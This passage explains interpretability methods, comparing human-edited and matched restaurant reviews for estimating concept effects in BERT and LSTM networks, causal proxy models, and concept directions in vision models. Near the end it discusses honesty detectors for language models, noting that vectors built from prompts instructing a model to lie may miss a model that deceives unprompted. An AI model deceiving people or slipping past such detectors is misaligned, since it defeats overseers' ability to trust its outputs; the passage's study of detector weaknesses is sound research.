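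Matching also requires labels for the other aspects. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) repeated the comparison with one or two of CEBaB's aspects unlabelled. The table shows the errors for BERT, measured as the distance between the estimated and actual change in the network's output. *MCCE*'s method adds variables derived from the text to stand in for the missing labels. A causal proxy model is a copy of the network trained to predict the effects of edits.

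| Method | One aspect unlabelled | Two aspects unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Matched review | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| S-Learner | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Causal proxy model | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| *MCCE*'s method | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Matching performed worst, but its error was the same with one aspect missing as with two, so missing labels may not be the main reason. Using a single matched review is also imprecise, because that review may differ from the original in length, cuisine and style. Averaging several matches reduces random differences like these, but not differences that are correlated with the concept. If restaurants with good food are usually more expensive, matched reviews with good food will also tend to describe more expensive restaurants.

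### Training on human edits or matched reviews

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) introduced causal proxy models in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They trained these models on human edits and, separately, on matched reviews, which gives the most direct comparison of the two kinds of data.

A proxy starts as a copy of the network under study and learns two tasks. It learns to match the original network's output on an ordinary review. It also learns to take that review plus a marker for a change, such as "food becomes negative", and produce the original network's output on a second text that has this change. After training, the proxy can estimate the effect of the change from the review and the marker alone.

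One set of proxies was trained on 19,684 pairs in which the second text was a human edit, and the other on 74,574 pairs in which it was an existing review with the desired combination of aspect labels. Another version uses no marker. It replaces a fixed part of the proxy's activations with the values they take when the proxy processes another review, such as one that describes bad food. This forces the proxy to keep information about food in that part.

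The numbers in the table are errors, so lower is better. The LSTM is a small network without BERT's extensive pretraining. For the last row, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 some of the pairs as examples, asked it to write the changed review, and ran the LSTM on the result.

| Network studied and method | Best earlier method | Matched reviews | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, proxy with a marker | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
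| LSTM, proxy with replaced activations | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| LSTM, texts written by GPT-3 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

For the proxies, matched reviews gave roughly two fifths to half the improvement that human edits did. This is a good result for data that needs no rewriting, though it took nearly four times as many pairs. For GPT-3, matched reviews were poor examples, perhaps because they prompt it to write a different review instead of editing the original.

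Pairing mattered more than extra text. When Wu and colleagues gave the S-Learner the human edits as additional data, its error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The proxies gained much more because they learned how the network's output changes from one text in a pair to the other.

Training on human edits had an advantage unrelated to how well the edits isolate a concept, because the reference answers in the test were also human edits. In CEBaB, the same worker could write edits for both training and testing. A proxy trained on human edits could learn the workers' habits. Individual styles were hard to recognize, but habits the workers shared, such as reversing an opinion with "great" or "terrible", would still help. A fairer test would use reference edits written by different people under different instructions.

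Wu and colleagues also used the proxies to explain the proxies' own outputs instead of the original network's. In this test, the version with replaced activations had slightly lower error on the LSTM with matched reviews than with human edits (0.41 compared with 0.42). Its error with matched reviews was somewhat higher on GPT-2 (0.41 compared with 0.36), and the gap remained large on RoBERTa (0.63 compared with 0.37). Training on matched reviews can therefore sometimes produce a network whose responses to a concept are easy to predict, even when matched reviews are less useful for explaining an existing network.

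The version with replaced activations also gives each concept a location in the proxy. For a sentence about loud music and friendly waiters, the part assigned to noise responded most to "loud", and the part assigned to service responded to "friendly" and "waiters" but also, wrongly, to "delicious". However, training had forced the proxy to keep the concepts apart, and the original network may store them elsewhere or mix them together.

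On LIBERTy's artificial texts, matching did better than edits written by a language model. Together with the proxy results, this suggests that matched pairs are a reasonable substitute when the important confounders have labels and there are many texts to choose from. Human edits are more useful when either condition isn't met.

### Matching by the network's own measure

Matching is harder for photographs, because two pictures almost never differ in only one concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* therefore uses the activations of the network under study to measure how similar images are. To study the change from 2 to 3 in handwritten digits, the researchers run the network on equal numbers of 2s and 3s, then pair each 2 with a different 3 so that the total distance between paired activations is as small as possible.

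This matching does not affect the average concept vector. Every 2 and every 3 is used exactly once, so however the researchers pair them, the average difference equals the difference between the average 3 and the average 2. If the 3s in the collection have thicker strokes than the 2s, the vector will include stroke thickness.

The matching can change how consistent the pairs look. The study measures consistency by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference of the other pairs. Choosing nearby images removes some unrelated variation, which should raise this score. The baseline is random pairs that needn't go from 2 to 3. A score above that baseline shows that 2s and 3s differ consistently, but not that matching produced anything like an edited pair. Randomly pairing the same 2s with the same 3s would be a better baseline.

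The study's main finding doesn't depend on the matching. Across 46 vision models and ten concepts, the researchers found a consistent direction within one kind of image in 99.1% of tests. When they tested a direction from one kind of image, such as digits, on another, such as raised fingers, the match was better than the baseline in only 52.2% of tests.

In one image classifier, 8 of the 12 combinations of source and test images for the change from 2 to 3 showed no detectable shared direction. All 12 showed one in a CLIP model, which learns from images with captions, but the similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image.

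A vector can therefore be free of confounders and still work only for the kind of input it came from. For example, a vector derived from perfectly edited restaurant reviews might detect disappointment with a meal but not with a film.

### From paired prompts to natural text

This limitation matters for detectors of properties such as honesty in language models. A researcher could ask a model the same question twice, telling it to answer truthfully in one prompt and to lie in the other, then build a vector from the difference in activations. The topic is the same in both prompts, so it can't be a confounder. But the instruction differs, and the vector may partly represent having been told to lie. A detector using this vector could then separate the paired prompts perfectly but still miss a model that deceives someone without being told to.

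Varying the wording of the instruction would stop the vector from depending on one phrase, but every deceptive example would still contain an instruction to deceive. Ordinary labelled examples can include uninstructed lies, though these may cluster in certain topics or styles. A test on natural text therefore needs honest and dishonest answers on the same topics, with no instruction that reveals which is which.

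Liu and colleagues judge other methods by how well they agree with classifiers trained on text pairs. This comparison relies on the assumption that the pairs identify the concept correctly, so it can't test that assumption.

None of the experiments described here tests on natural text whether a vector from edited pairs works better than one from ordinary labels for the same concept. It is therefore unsettled whether the advantage of pairs transfers to honesty detectors, or to any detector used outside the data that defined it.

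CEBaB could be used to test whether edited pairs measure a concept better than ordinary labels do. A researcher could build three vectors for food quality, using the same number of texts for each: one from randomly chosen original reviews, one from original reviews selected so that service is equally good in the good-food and bad-food groups, and one from edited pairs. The researcher would then test the vectors on new, unedited reviews in which one of food and service is good and the other is bad. If balancing the service labels worked as well as editing, the remaining reason to use edits would be to control for confounders that nobody has labelled. Repeating the test on hotel or film reviews would show whether any gain holds for other subjects.
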